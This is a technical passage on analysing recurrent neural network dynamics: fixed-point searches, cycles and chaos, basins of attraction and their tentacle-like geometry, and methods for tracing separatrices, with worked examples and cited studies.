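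They also tested linearisation on the moving-average network by replacing it with 2,000 linear systems, one for each slow point. At every moment, the system for the nearest slow point determined the motion. After a pulse, the network has to store the new value and move the previous value into the place of the older one. The linear version stored the new value with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but the error for the moved value was 0.074, or a typical error of about 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. The slow points had q just below 10⁻¹⁰. This limit was a compromise, because a lower one makes each linear system more accurate while a higher one covers more of the sheet. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, describe the same two difficulties: choosing which fixed point to linearise around and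 the accumulation of errors.

### What the search methods guarantee

Minimising q is not guaranteed to find every fixed point, but it works for almost any network whose Jacobian one can compute, which is probably why it is so widely used. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) is a toolbox that finds fixed points and the linearised dynamics around them in networks built with the programming library TensorFlow, and it now also supports PyTorch.

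Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, replaced separate searches with a walk along a curve. They choose a direction c and consider all states v at which the network's next movement is parallel to it:

tanh(Wv) − v = αc

where α is a number that may be positive, negative or zero. With N units, these are N equations for N + 1 unknowns (the state and α), so the solutions normally form a curve, which they call a *directional fibre*. Every fixed point lies on it, because a fixed point solves the equation with α = 0. A computer can follow the curve in small steps and record each place where α reaches zero.

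When a numerical method follows a curve, a step may jump to another part of it. Katz and Reggia prove that, if W is invertible and c meets certain conditions, they can calculate a step size at each point that prevents such jumps and keeps the walk from turning back on itself. This guarantees an accurate walk, but the walk may still miss parts of the curve, which can consist of separate pieces. On one network with 64 units, the walk found 694 fixed points that an existing solver missed, and the solver found 476 that the walk missed, so the network had at least 1,170 fixed points.

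Fixed points can be computed exactly in networks of *rectified linear units*. A unit with value z outputs max(z, 0), so the update map is linear as long as no unit's value changes sign. With M units there are 2^M combinations of signs, and each one defines a region of the state space with its own linear map. Solving a system of linear equations gives each map's fixed point, which is a fixed point of the network only if it lies in that map's region.

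For example, take a single unit with z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) + max(z(t), 0) + h. When h = −1, solving for a fixed point gives −2 if we assume z is negative and 2 if we assume z is positive. Both solutions have the sign we assumed, so the unit has an attractor at −2 (where the slope is 0.5) and a repeller at 2 (where it is 1.5). When h = 1, assuming z is negative gives 2 and assuming z is positive gives −2. Both solutions contradict the assumption, so the unit has no fixed point.

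In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) call solutions on the wrong side *virtual* and use them to guide the search. Their algorithm, SCYFI, starts with a random region and solves its equations. If the solution is virtual, SCYFI next tries the region where that solution lies. After a set number of failures, it starts again from a random region. SCYFI solves for fixed points exactly instead of accepting small values of q, so it does not return ghosts as fixed points. In networks constructed around one known fixed point, the number of regions it had to try grew at most polynomially with the number of units, for reasonable choices of eigenvalues.

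Eisenmann and colleagues prove that SCYFI finds every fixed point and cycle it searches for if it restarts enough times, but nobody knows in advance how many restarts are enough. For large networks, they had no complete list to check its results against.

Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, provide such a list for one class of networks. A network has *rank* R if its weight matrix is the product of an N × R and an R × N matrix. All its fixed points then lie in a space of only R dimensions. Each rectified linear unit divides this space with one flat boundary, and N boundaries can create at most

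1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 + …

regions, where the sum continues up to the number of ways to choose R units out of N. For 100 units and rank 2, this gives 5,051 regions instead of 2¹⁰⁰, so a computer can solve the equations for every one of them. The method is certain to find all the fixed points, at a cost that grows as N^R.

Pals and colleagues tested this on a network that had learned to remember one of eight angles and appeared to have a ring attractor. The network had exactly 17 fixed points, all on or inside the apparent ring. With the same number of matrix inversions, SCYFI generally missed some of them. Pals and colleagues point out that SCYFI could be faster in other cases, since its speed depends on the network's dynamics, and that their method requires a lot of computation at moderate ranks. One can also combine the two methods by restricting SCYFI to the regions that the network can reach.

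Analysts can list every stable state only for piecewise-linear networks of low rank. They could fit such a network to the activity of an LSTM or a full-rank tanh network, but they would then be listing the stable states of the fitted network, which may differ from those of the original.

### Attractors that are not points

A fixed-point search misses the alternation between +0.9575 and −0.9575 in the tanh unit with a self-connection of −2. It returns only the fixed point at 0, which it correctly classifies as a repeller because the slope there is −2, and so it finds no attractor.

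Sussillo and Barak ran into a larger version of this problem in a 200-unit network that produced sine waves at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. For every input, the attractor was the oscillation, and the fixed point they found in the middle of it had two unstable directions. The fixed point still indicated the frequency of the wave, which closely matched the imaginary part of its complex pair of unstable eigenvalues. An unstable spiral like this suggests that there may be a cycle around it, but only a simulation can confirm that.

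The basic test is to run the frozen map for a long time from many starts and check whether each run ends at an attractor on the list. For the runs that don't, one discards the first part and measures the distance between the states x(t) and x(t+k) for different delays k. How this distance changes over the rest of the run distinguishes three cases.

As a network settles onto an attracting cycle of length k, the distance between its current state and its state k steps later shrinks to zero. For the unit with self-connection −2, this distance settles at about 1.915 for k = 1 and at zero for k = 2.

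In *quasi-periodic* motion, the state goes round a closed curve without ever returning exactly to where it was. For example, a state that advances by 1 radian per step around a circle has gone round seven times after 44 steps and is only 0.018 radians from its starting position. After 710 steps it is within 0.0001 radians. A return test with a tolerance of 0.02 would falsely detect a cycle of length 44. The mistake can be identified because the distance between states 44 steps apart stays at 0.018 however long one waits, instead of shrinking as it would if the state were converging to a cycle.

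In *chaos*, the state sometimes comes back close to an earlier position but then follows an increasingly different path from the one it took before. A single unit with x(t+1) = 1.9x(t) − 3.8·max(x(t) − 0.5, 0) behaves this way. It has fixed points at 0 and about 0.655, both unstable. A state that starts between 0 and 1 eventually moves around between 0.095 and 0.95 and never settles. Two states that differ by one millionth are about 0.1 apart after some 18 steps.

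The largest *Lyapunov exponent* is the average rate, per step, at which a tiny displacement grows along a trajectory, measured on a logarithmic scale. To estimate it, one multiplies a random vector of length 1 by the Jacobian at the current state, records the logarithm of its new length, rescales it to length 1 and repeats this at the next state. The average of the logarithms approaches the exponent. For a single unit, the exponent is the average of ln|slope|, which is about −1.79 for the tanh unit that alternates between ±0.9575 and ln 1.9 ≈ 0.64 for the chaotic unit.

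A negative largest Lyapunov exponent indicates a fixed point or a cycle, and a positive one in a bounded network indicates chaos. Zero is harder to interpret, since quasi-periodic motion, an exact line attractor and a network at a bifurcation all produce it. In networks that approximate continuous time, a smooth oscillation also usually has an exponent near zero, because its period is rarely a whole number of simulation steps and it therefore looks quasi-periodic in the step-by-step map. The return test gives the wrong answer if the run ends while the network is still near a ghost or in a long chaotic phase before settling.

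Each point on a cycle of length k is a fixed point of the map applied k times, so one can also search for cycles by replacing F in q with this repeated map. SCYFI does the equivalent with linear equations, up to a length the user chooses. Eisenmann and colleagues applied it to a network with six state variables and 20 rectified linear units that they had fitted to the voltage of a rodent's cortical neuron. The neuron's spiking corresponded to a stable cycle of 39 steps, which a list of fixed points would have left out.

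Such a search does not find chaos directly. In the chaotic unit above, each step multiplies a displacement by 1.9 in size, so every cycle is unstable, and a search would return a growing collection of unstable cycles and no attractor. In their later work on manifolds, Eisenmann and colleagues prove that a piecewise-linear network has chaotic dynamics by showing that a saddle's stable manifold crosses its unstable one (the states that lead back to the saddle when time runs in reverse). This is stronger evidence than a positive estimate from a finite run, although the chaotic states it reveals need not attract nearby states. Fixed points may offer little help in large chaotic networks. *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and Kurth, 2025) starts from the observation that even the locations of fixed points are unknown in high-dimensional systems.

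### How a count goes wrong

Researchers use the arrangement of fixed points to compare networks as well as to explain them. Maheswaranathan and Williams, in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, found that the geometry of the activity varied greatly between architectures, while the fixed points and the transitions between them often looked the same. Miscounting the fixed points can therefore create a false difference between two networks or hide a real one.

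| Error | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| The search misses a saddle | Too few saddles; the number of attractors stays correct |
| One point appears twice | Too many points |
| Two nearby points are merged | Too few points |
| The tolerance is too loose | Too many points, because slow points pass as fixed |
| The tolerance is too strict for the optimiser to reach | Too few points |
| The list includes points that no trajectory visits | Too many for explaining the task, though correct as an inventory |
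| The search covers only visited regions | Too few as an inventory, though often enough for explaining the task |
| An attractor is a cycle or chaotic | Too few attractors |

Some of these errors raise the count and others lower it, so the total can look plausible even when the list is wrong. The distance for merging duplicates has to match the search's tolerance. Katz and Reggia treat two points as the same if they differ by less than 2⁻²¹ (about 0.0000005) in every coordinate, which suits their very accurate solutions. A search on the single tanh unit that stops as soon as q falls below 10⁻¹² can be off by 0.0000017 at the attractor, and by much more in a network with a slope near 1. Under their rule, it could count one attractor several times. Too large a merging distance can combine distinct points near a bifurcation. With the input held at 0.5328, the unit's lower attractor and its separatrix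 are only about 0.0075 apart, and merging them would remove a memory from the list.

Katz and Reggia separate fixed points from slow points by calculating the largest movement that rounding errors could produce at a given state and rejecting any point that moves more. Some of the existing solver's points fell near this limit, but in the 64-unit network at most 86 were doubtful, too few to explain the walk's lead of 218.

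For tanh networks, another check for missing fixed points needs no further search. In continuous time, each fixed point counts as +1 if it has an even number of unstable directions and −1 if it has an odd number. If the list is complete and no eigenvalue is exactly zero, these values sum to 1, because the flow points inwards everywhere far from the origin. (For a network that advances in steps, only real eigenvalues above 1 count as unstable here.) The pair of unconnected units has four attractors, four saddles and one repeller, so its sum is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1.

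Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network gives 8 − 16 + 2 = −6, so at least seven fixed points must be missing from the list of 26. Symmetry alone also shows that the list is incomplete. With the pulses off, the network's equations have no constant term, so the origin is a fixed point and every other fixed point has a mirror image on the opposite side of it. The total must therefore be odd, not 26. The missing points probably lie away from the trajectories that supplied the 600 starts, and they do not affect the evidence from the pulse experiment.

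## Measuring basins of attraction

A complete list of attractors does not show how many states lead to each one. Two networks can both have two attractors with a saddle between them, yet one network may reach both attractors equally often while the other nearly always ends at one of them.

The usual way to measure a basin's size is to hold the input constant, run the network from random starting states until it settles, and count how many runs end at each attractor. The fraction of runs that end at an attractor estimates its *basin stability*. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) introduced this measure in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* because eigenvalues describe only small displacements. In their model of a rainforest that can turn into savanna, the forest's eigenvalue stays the same as the climate dries, but the forest's basin shrinks. Strong deforestation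 could then tip the forest into savanna long before drought alone would.

Each run either reaches the attractor or doesn't, so if a share p of T starts reach it, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/T). With 1,200 starts and a true share of 1/6, this is about 1.1 percentage points. The number of units doesn't appear in the formula. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) points out that a high-dimensional system therefore needs no more starts than a small one, although its runs may take longer to settle.

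Small basins need many more starts. Estimating a basin's share with an error of a tenth of that share takes 500 starts if the share is 1/6 and about 100,000 if it is 1/1,000. Sampling can also miss a small basin entirely, just as a search can miss a fixed point.

The runs also have to last long enough. When the single tanh unit runs without input from starts drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, about 0.1% of the runs have not come close to an attractor after twelve steps. It's better to report these runs separately than to assign them to the nearest attractor. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025), a study of model neurons, used 10,000 random starts and ran each for 20,000 steps. It attributes speckles in one of its basin plots to differences in how long runs from different starts take to reach an attractor.

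### The share depends on where the starts come from

When the single unit's input is 0.5, the lower attractor is at −0.802 and the separatrix is at −0.585. The percentage of starting states that end at the lower attractor depends on the range they are drawn from, even though the unit and its basins stay the same. It is about 21% for states drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, 47% between −10 and 10, and zero between −0.5 and 0.5.

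Schultz and colleagues therefore define basin stability relative to a probability distribution, which should describe the disturbances that the system is likely to meet. For a decision, the natural distribution is the set of states in which the network enters the period that settles the choice, including the noise from trial to trial. The share is then an estimate of how often the network makes each choice. Starts drawn uniformly from a large box answer a different question, namely whether there are attractors that normal trials never reach. (Most of the starts between −10 and 10 are states that the unit can't even produce.)

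A simple check is to repeat the estimate with a different region. Menck and colleagues did this for their networks of oscillators and found no qualitative difference.

### Basins that form during learning

*Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* tracks basins of attraction during the training of an 81-unit network. The network received six random patterns of +1s and −1s in turn, while a Hebbian rule adjusted the weights, strengthening connections between units with matching activity. At various times, the researchers copied the weights, switched off the input and examined the network with those weights held fixed.

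They used three kinds of starting state: the six patterns themselves, copies of the patterns with up to 0.5 added to or subtracted from each number, and 1,000 random states from a cube with sides of length 10. Starting from the patterns and their noisy copies shows which attractor represents each pattern and whether its basin is large enough to tolerate the noise. The random states can also reveal spurious attractors, which correspond to no pattern.

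At first the network had one attractor, at the origin. By time 200 it had two, one for the third pattern and one shared by the other five. By time 500 the fifth and sixth patterns each had their own attractor, but by time 2,000 the fifth again shared one. When training ended at time 6,000, the network had five attractors for the six patterns, plus three spurious attractors. Training on a second set of six random patterns produced a separate attractor for each, so the outcome depended on the particular patterns.

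Most attractors appeared or disappeared in saddle-node bifurcations, as the single unit's lower attractor does. For example, one pair of attractors vanished between times 508.9 and 509.0. Attractors also vanished this way when the network finished the first set of patterns and started on a new one, which is how it forgot an old memory.

The share of random starts that end in a basin would be a poor measure of what this network has learned. With the input off, every attractor has a mirror image, as in the flip-flop network, and so does its basin. Random starts from a cube centred on the origin must therefore reach both attractors equally often, even though in at least one such pair one attractor was a memory and the other was spurious. Distinguishing the two requires starts near the patterns.

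These results come from a network with symmetric weights, but saddle-node bifurcations also occur in networks without that symmetry.

### Slices and grids

The basins' shares don't show how they are arranged, so researchers usually choose a plane in the state space, start the network from every point of a grid on it, and colour each point by the attractor it leads to. The Hopfield study did this with twelve parallel planes of 101 × 101 points, or about 122,000 runs. Two of the state's 81 numbers varied within each plane, a third changed from plane to plane, and the other 78 were zero. None of the planes contained an attractor, so the pictures show where the boundaries cross these planes but not how far any attractor is from the boundary of its basin.

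Basins can look very different depending on where the plane is placed. Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, studied a ring of 83 oscillators, each of which adjusts its phase towards those of its two neighbours. The attractors are states in which the phases make a whole number of turns around the ring. A slice centred on a random state showed scattered fragments of many basins. A slice centred on an attractor with 15 turns showed that attractor's basin in the middle, with the other basins in layers around it.

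Separate fragments in a slice can belong to one connected basin, just as a plane can cut a bent tube in two places. In the ring, the fragments must be connected because the system runs in continuous time. In a network that updates in discrete steps, a basin may consist of disconnected pieces if the update map isn't invertible, and a slice can't show whether the fragments connect outside it.

In large networks, a random slice around one attractor can also miss another basin that begins close by. With 1,000 units, for example, a step of length 1 in a random direction typically moves the state only about 0.03 along any given line, including the line toward that basin. A plane through three attractors, or through two attractors and the saddle between them, is more informative.

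In low dimensions, one can map the whole basin instead of a slice. *Effortless estimation of basins of attraction* (Datseris and Wagemakers, 2021) presents a method that divides part of the state space into cells and marks each cell that a run passes through. By default, the method treats 100 consecutive steps in cells the run has already visited as evidence of an attractor. Later runs can stop early if they reach a known attractor or stay in the cells of a known basin for ten steps. The method does not need a list of attractors in advance, and it finds cycles and chaotic attractors as well as fixed points.

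The result depends on the size of the cells. In a three-variable climate model, two of the three attractors were so close together that a grid with fewer than 100 cells per dimension would have merged them. A slow point can cause the opposite error. If the single unit takes 2,200 steps to pass a ghost, it can easily spend more than 100 of them in one cell, and with the default setting the method would then record an attractor that doesn't exist.

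Memory is the main limit on measuring basins with a grid. A grid with 21 cells along each of ten dimensions has about 17 trillion cells, more than a desktop computer can store. Datseris and Wagemakers recommend random sampling for high-dimensional systems, which include nearly all trained networks of practical size.

One can also train a classifier on starting points with known outcomes, then use it to predict the outcomes of new ones. Shena, Kaloudis and colleagues (2021), in *On the approximation of basins of attraction using deep neural networks*, tried this on the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection. The classifier was right for 97% of starting points when the boundaries were clear, but only for about 88% when they were *fractal*, with new detail at every magnification.

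### Volume and margin

A basin can be large even though its attractor lies close to the boundary. In the single unit, with starts uniform between −1 and 1, the share of starts that settle at the lower attractor falls from 50% at zero input to 21% at an input of 0.5. Just before the attractor disappears at an input of 0.533, the share is still about 15%. The distance from the attractor to the separatrix, called the *margin*, falls from 0.96 to 0.22 over the same inputs and reaches zero when the attractor disappears. The margin is therefore a much better indicator that the memory is about to vanish.

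In high dimensions the two measures can differ enormously. Before Zhang and Strogatz, one group had measured the ring's basins by random sampling. Another had measured the distance from each attractor to the boundary of its basin and treated the basin as a cube of that size. The two groups reached different formulas for how basin size depends on the number of turns. Zhang and Strogatz repeated both measurements. Cubes based on the distances at which random lines first left the basins covered at most 10⁻³⁴ of the state space, so nearly all of every basin lay outside its cube.

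Some of this comes from dimension alone. A cube 90% as wide as another has 90% of its length in one dimension, but only about 0.003% of its volume in 100 dimensions. The basins also had an unusual shape, and straight lines from an attractor often left its basin and entered it again further out. Zhang and Strogatz compare such a basin to an octopus, with a compact head around the attractor and long tentacles that contain almost all the volume.

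Sampling gave the right formula for the large basins but missed the small ones. Ten million random starts never reached 24 of the ring's 41 attractors.

Zhang and Strogatz argue that tentacles should be common. If every basin fits in a box narrower than the state space by some fixed proportion, the number of basins needed to fill the space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A set of N unconnected tanh units has enough basins, because it has 2ᴺ attractors, each with a basin half as wide as the space. A network of 1,000 units with eight attractors has too few for all its basins to be that narrow.

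This doesn't prove that such a network has tentacles. Suppose three directions determine the outcome and displacements along the other 997 simply die out. Each basin could then be a plain wedge that stretches across the whole space, and a straight line from its attractor would leave it at most once. Zhang and Strogatz acknowledge that basins can stretch across the space without tentacles, but they expect tentacles to be typical. *Rare but stable* (2026) reports an exception in a model of oscillators that also move. There the probability of returning to certain rare states fell to zero as the disturbance grew, which means that their basins were compact and had no tentacles. The same test works on a trained network: increase the size of random kicks from an attractor and see whether the return rate levels off or goes to zero. (A level return rate fits a wedge as well as tentacles, so one also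 has to look for lines that leave and re-enter.)

The margin has two common definitions. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) uses the smallest disturbance that can push the system out of the basin. The other definition uses the size at which the network stops returning reliably after disturbances in random directions. For a flat boundary in 600 dimensions, a random disturbance has to be about 19 times the shortest distance to the boundary to cross it 10% of the time, because most of its length runs parallel to the boundary. A network can therefore return to a memory after large random disturbances but leave the memory's basin after a much smaller one directed at the boundary.

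### Heads and tentacles in recurrent networks

In *Basin Geometry and Reliable Recall of Dynamical Memories in Reservoir Computing*, Kong and Lai (2026) found a similar geometry in *reservoir computers*. These are recurrent networks whose internal connections usually stay fixed, often at random values, while training adjusts only the readout. Feeding the output back in lets the network run on its own. Kong and Lai's networks stored six or ten periodic signals, each as a separate attractor. To recall a signal, Kong and Lai fed the network a short piece of it (the cue) and then let the network run on its own.

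In slices centred on a stored signal, the signal's basin had a solid region around the signal and thin tentacles interwoven with those of the other memories. In a slice around a random state, nearly the whole area was a fine mixture of basins. None of the basins was small, however. When Kong and Lai ran the six-memory network from 1,200 random states, every run ended at one of the six memories. The shares were unequal but all of the order of 1/6.

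They measured the mixing with the *uncertainty exponent*. One runs the network from many starts, moves each start by a small distance ε, runs it again, and records the fraction f(ε) of starts that now lead to a different attractor. Over a range of distances, this fraction often follows

f(ε) ∝ ε^α

where α is the exponent. A smooth boundary has α = 1, so knowing the starting state ten times more precisely makes a tenth as many outcomes uncertain. Kong and Lai found α = 0.086 for six memories and 0.018 for ten. At 0.018, precision 100,000 times finer still leaves 10^(−0.09), or about 81%, of the uncertain fraction. At 0.086 it leaves about 37%. Halving the uncertain fraction would take about 3,200 times more precision with six memories and about 5 × 10¹⁶ times more with ten, which is beyond ordinary double-precision arithmetic.

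These exponents describe the scales that Kong and Lai tested. If the tentacles have a minimum thickness, the exponent would rise to 1 at distances well below it. Kong and Lai call the mixed regions "riddled-like" because they do not claim that the basins are *riddled*, which would require every neighbourhood of every point in a basin, however small, to contain a sizeable set of states that lead elsewhere.

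Such mixing can also make the computed shares unreliable. Schultz and colleagues estimated shares at different levels of numerical precision. In a pendulum with fractal boundaries, the precision changed the outcomes of individual starts, but the shares stayed mostly within the sampling error. In a map with intermingled riddled basins, the shares changed by up to 50%. They recommend repeating the estimate at lower precision and comparing the change with the sampling error. For a network, this can mean running it in both single and double precision. Networks defined in continuous time also need a solver check. *The tentacles landscape* (2026) cites work on packed spheres in which standard optimisers assigned starts to the wrong basins and made the boundaries look fractal when they weren't.

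### Why recall still works

A short cue can recall the right memory even if a tiny error can change the outcome almost anywhere. Kong and Lai explain that the cue both sets the starting state and drives the network while it lasts, which brings together states that began far apart. The driven network has a single stable response, so its echo index is 1. The cue has to last until the remaining difference between states is small enough to fit in the head of the basin.

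To measure this, they drove one copy of a network with a cue for 300 steps, started a second copy in a random state, and gave both the same continuation of the cue. The distance between the copies shrank roughly exponentially, from a typical initial value d₀ at a rate λ_sync per step. They measured the radius of the head, r_head, by kicking the freely running network in random directions from states along the memory, and finding the size at which it returned less than 90% of the time. Recall should become reliable when d₀·exp(−λ_sync·t) has fallen to r_head, which gives

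t = ln(d₀/r_head)/λ_sync

Kong and Lai use d₀ ≈ √(2N/3), the typical distance between two states whose N numbers are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. For example, in a network of 600 units, d₀ is 20. If the head has radius 0.5 and the distance shrinks at a rate of 0.4 per step, the cue has to last ln(40)/0.4 ≈ 9.2 steps. Halving the head's radius would add only 1.7 steps, even though it would reduce the head's volume by a factor of 2⁶⁰⁰.

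Kong and Lai compared this formula with the shortest cue that gave the right memory from at least 90% of random starts. They tested many memories in networks with different settings, without fitting anything to the recall times. The predictions were off by 0.65 steps on average, with an R² of 0.98. This is strong evidence that the cue length depends on the head rather than the total size of the basin. The R² alone would be weaker evidence, because λ_sync may account for much of the variation between networks. Within one network, λ_sync varied little from memory to memory, so differences between its memories must come mainly from the heads.

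It is uncertain how far this extends to networks trained on decisions, because most of the evidence concerns reservoir computers that store periodic signals. Kong and Lai show one slice from a recurrent network trained by backpropagation with *low-rank adaptation*, which learns a restricted change to the weights, and they include other networks of this kind in the recall-time test. They say that the single example doesn't establish the geometry for recurrent networks in general. The basins of a flip-flop network with eight attractors would have to be measured to find out whether they have tentacles or are plain wedges.

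### Choosing a measure

Total volume is the right measure for Menck and colleagues' original question, even when basins have tentacles. After a very large random disturbance, Kong and Lai's six-memory network would return to its old memory about one time in six. But this figure does not predict how the network responds to small disturbances, which it survives almost every time if it starts in the head of the basin. For a decision, the relevant measurement is at the network's state when the input ends, which may be far from any attractor.

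| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How often does the network make each choice? | Shares of starts drawn from the states in which trials enter the period |
| Are there attractors that normal trials never reach? | Random starts from a wide region |
| How are the basins arranged? | Several slices, including some through attractors and saddles |
| How much random noise does a memory or choice survive? | Return rate after random kicks of increasing size |
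| How precisely must one know a state to predict its outcome? | Uncertainty exponent in the region around that state |
| What is the smallest disturbance that changes the choice? | Shortest distance from the current state to the separatrix |

Random kicks are a poor way to find this shortest distance, because in a large network they almost never point toward the nearest part of the separatrix. Finding the distance requires locating the separatrix itself.

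## Tracing the separatrix

A separatrix has no volume, so a random state is almost never on it, and a network that starts even slightly to one side moves away from it. The methods for finding it all apply to the frozen-input map. They range from those that need little compute and return a single point to those that need much more and return most of the surface.

### Bisection

The method that takes the least computation needs only two states that lead to different attractors. We run the network from their midpoint, then use the midpoint to replace whichever state leads to the same attractor. The new states are half as far apart and still have the boundary between them. For the single tanh unit with an input of 0.5, we can start from the attractors at −0.802 and 0.986. The first three midpoints, 0.092, −0.355 and −0.5785, lead to the upper attractor, and the fourth, −0.690, leads to the lower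 one. After 20 halvings, the gap is about a million times smaller, and we know the boundary at −0.585 to within 0.000002.

This takes 20 runs however many units the network has, but runs that start closer to the boundary take longer. In this example, each halving adds about 2.5 steps. If displacements from the boundary grow by 1% per step, each halving adds about 70 steps, and the last run is well over a thousand steps longer than the first.

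Bisection finds one crossing on one line. The boundary of a 64-unit network has 63 dimensions, so a grid with ten points along each would take 10⁶³ crossings. If the line crosses the boundary several times, bisection returns only one crossing and does not reveal the others. With three or more attractors, a midpoint may lead to a third attractor, and the search can then end at a different boundary from the intended one. The distance from a state on the line to the crossing is an upper limit on that state's distance to the boundary, since the boundary may be closer in another direction.

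*Edge tracking* extends bisection by running the final pair of states forwards. The two states travel along the boundary together while the gap between them slowly grows, and one bisects again whenever the gap exceeds a set limit. The pair usually ends up near a saddle, so edge tracking can also find saddles that a fixed-point search has missed.

### The left eigenvector at a saddle

Once a saddle is known, a single calculation from its Jacobian gives the direction of the boundary there. The unstable eigenvector is easily mistaken for the direction that decides between the two outcomes.

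Suppose a two-unit network has a saddle where the Jacobian has the rows (1.5, 0) and (1, 0.5). One step turns a small displacement (a, b) from the saddle into (1.5a, a + 0.5b). The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, and the eigenvector for 1.5 is (1, 1), so states leave the saddle along the diagonal. But which way they go along it depends only on the sign of a, because a grows by half at every step regardless of b.

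A push of (−0.1, 1) from the saddle points mostly towards the positive end of the diagonal. The displacement then becomes (−0.15, 0.4), (−0.225, 0.05), (−0.34, −0.2) and (−0.51, −0.44), and the state leaves on the negative side.

The general rule uses the *left eigenvector* of the unstable eigenvalue λ, which is the row vector w that satisfies wJ = λw. For any small displacement d, the next displacement is Jd, and

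w·(Jd) = (wJ)·d = λ(w·d)

The number w·d is therefore multiplied by λ at every step, so it grows in size and keeps its sign. If it is exactly zero, it stays zero, and the displacement has no unstable part. The displacements with w·d = 0 form a flat surface of N − 1 dimensions through the saddle, and close to the saddle the boundary looks like this surface. So w is perpendicular to the boundary there, and the sign of w·d gives the side. In the example, w is (1, 0). It can be computed as an ordinary eigenvector of the transpose of the Jacobian.

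The left and right eigenvectors coincide if the Jacobian is symmetric, but training gives no reason to expect that it will be. The right (ordinary) eigenvector shows which units differ in activity once the network is heading toward one outcome or the other. In the example, both units differ equally. The left eigenvector shows which units could have changed the outcome, which in the example is only the first. An analyst who searched the recorded activity for units that distinguish the two choices would find both units.

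Near the saddle, the left eigenvector also gives the direction of the shortest push across the separatrix, because it is perpendicular to the boundary. The length of that push is the state's distance from the boundary, and a push along the right eigenvector, (1, 1), must be √2 ≈ 1.41 times as long. This factor grows as the angle between the two eigenvectors approaches 90°.

The flat approximation holds only near the saddle. Suppose we add 0.2b² to the update of the first number. The Jacobian at the saddle stays the same, but the push of (−0.1, 1) now leads to (0.05, 0.4) and then (0.107, 0.25), and the state leaves on the positive side. To find how far the approximation holds, one can move away from the saddle along the predicted surface and bisect across it at increasing distances. A network with several saddles, such as the three-channel flip-flop network, needs a separate approximation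 at each.

### Where nearby states separate

Two states on opposite sides of a separatrix end up far apart, however close they start. The *finite-time Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast states near a given starting state separate. To calculate it, one runs the network for T steps from that state, finds the largest factor s by which the run stretches a tiny displacement, and takes (ln s)/T. This is the Lyapunov exponent used earlier to recognise chaos, but computed over a short run for each starting state. When it is plotted across starting states, the separatrix appears as a ridge of high values.

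For the single tanh unit without input, the exponent at the separatrix is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for every T, because each step there doubles a displacement. For a run of ten steps from 0.1, the exponent is about −0.95, because most of those steps shrink displacements.

Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied this to a 100-unit network that outputs the sign of one of two inputs. With the inputs held constant, the network had two attractors and a saddle with one unstable direction. They computed the exponent over a grid of starting states on a plane through the saddle and found ridges where the saddle's stable manifold cuts the plane. The ridge matched the direction predicted by the linear approximation at the saddle and showed how the boundary curves farther away.

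Such a picture shows only a curve from a 99-dimensional surface, and a grid of 200 × 200 starting states takes at least 40,000 runs. A ridge can also appear where there is no boundary. Holding the single unit's input at 0.6 leaves one attractor, so there is no separatrix. Yet an eight-step run from −0.736, near the ghost of the old attractor, stretches small displacements by a factor of about 17, because one of two nearby states leaves the slow region slightly before the other. The exponent there is about 0.35, well above its surroundings, but over 20 steps it is negative everywhere. A ridge at a true boundary remains when the runs get longer, so one that disappears is probably a slow region.

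### Training a classifier on the basins

Another way to use many runs is to label each starting state with the attractor it reaches and train a classifier on the labels, as Shena and colleagues did for the Lorenz system. The classifier should be least certain near the boundary. In *Generative Learning of Separatrices* (August 2026), Crabtree, Georgiou and colleagues used this to locate boundaries. They run the trained classifier on each state many times, switching off a different random set of its units each time, and measure the uncertainty of the averaged output. They then take the 10% of states with the highest uncertainty and train a generative model on them to produce more states like them.

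They tested the method on the Lorenz system at a setting with two stable points and no chaotic attractor. They computed a reference boundary with continuation software, which uses the known equations to grow a surface outwards from a saddle. The states the classifier was uncertain about came within a set distance of 96.7% of the reference points, and the generative model raised this to 99%. It also roughly halved a measure of the average distance between the two sets of points, from 3.05 to 1.58. But the worst mismatch hardly changed, falling from 20.9 to 20.58, which is still more than the distance of about 20.1 between the two attractors.

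Crabtree and colleagues describe several ways the classifier can mislead. It is also uncertain where it has few training examples, so sparse sampling produces false boundaries. If one basin supplies most of the examples, the learned boundary tends to shift into the other basin. A finite classifier smooths out fractal boundaries. The cutoff keeps the most uncertain tenth of the states, whatever their actual uncertainty, so the method returns a band whose width depends on the cutoff. In a chemical reactor model, their analysis favoured keeping only the top 3%.

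The method needs only starting states and outcomes, not equations. This advantage is smaller for a trained network, whose update map is fully known. None of the three test systems was a recurrent network, and none had more than three variables.

### A function that is zero on the boundary

Near a saddle, the number w·d is zero on the boundary and is multiplied by a constant at every step. Dabholkar and Barak look for a function ψ of the state that behaves this way in the whole state space. They work in continuous time, where the condition is

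ψ(x(t)) = ψ(x(0))·e^(λt), with λ > 0

so that ψ grows exponentially along every trajectory. (For a network that advances in steps, the counterpart is ψ(F(x)) = e^λ·ψ(x).) Mathematicians call such a function a *Koopman eigenfunction* with eigenvalue λ, after the Koopman operator, which describes how functions of the state change as the state moves.

Because ψ grows by a factor of e^(λt) along each trajectory, it must be zero on the separatrix if it is finite and continuous there. The state doesn't move at the saddle, so ψ must also stay constant there, which is only possible if it is zero. Every other state on the separatrix converges to the saddle, so by continuity ψ must approach zero along its trajectory. A nonzero ψ would grow in magnitude instead, so ψ is zero at those states too.

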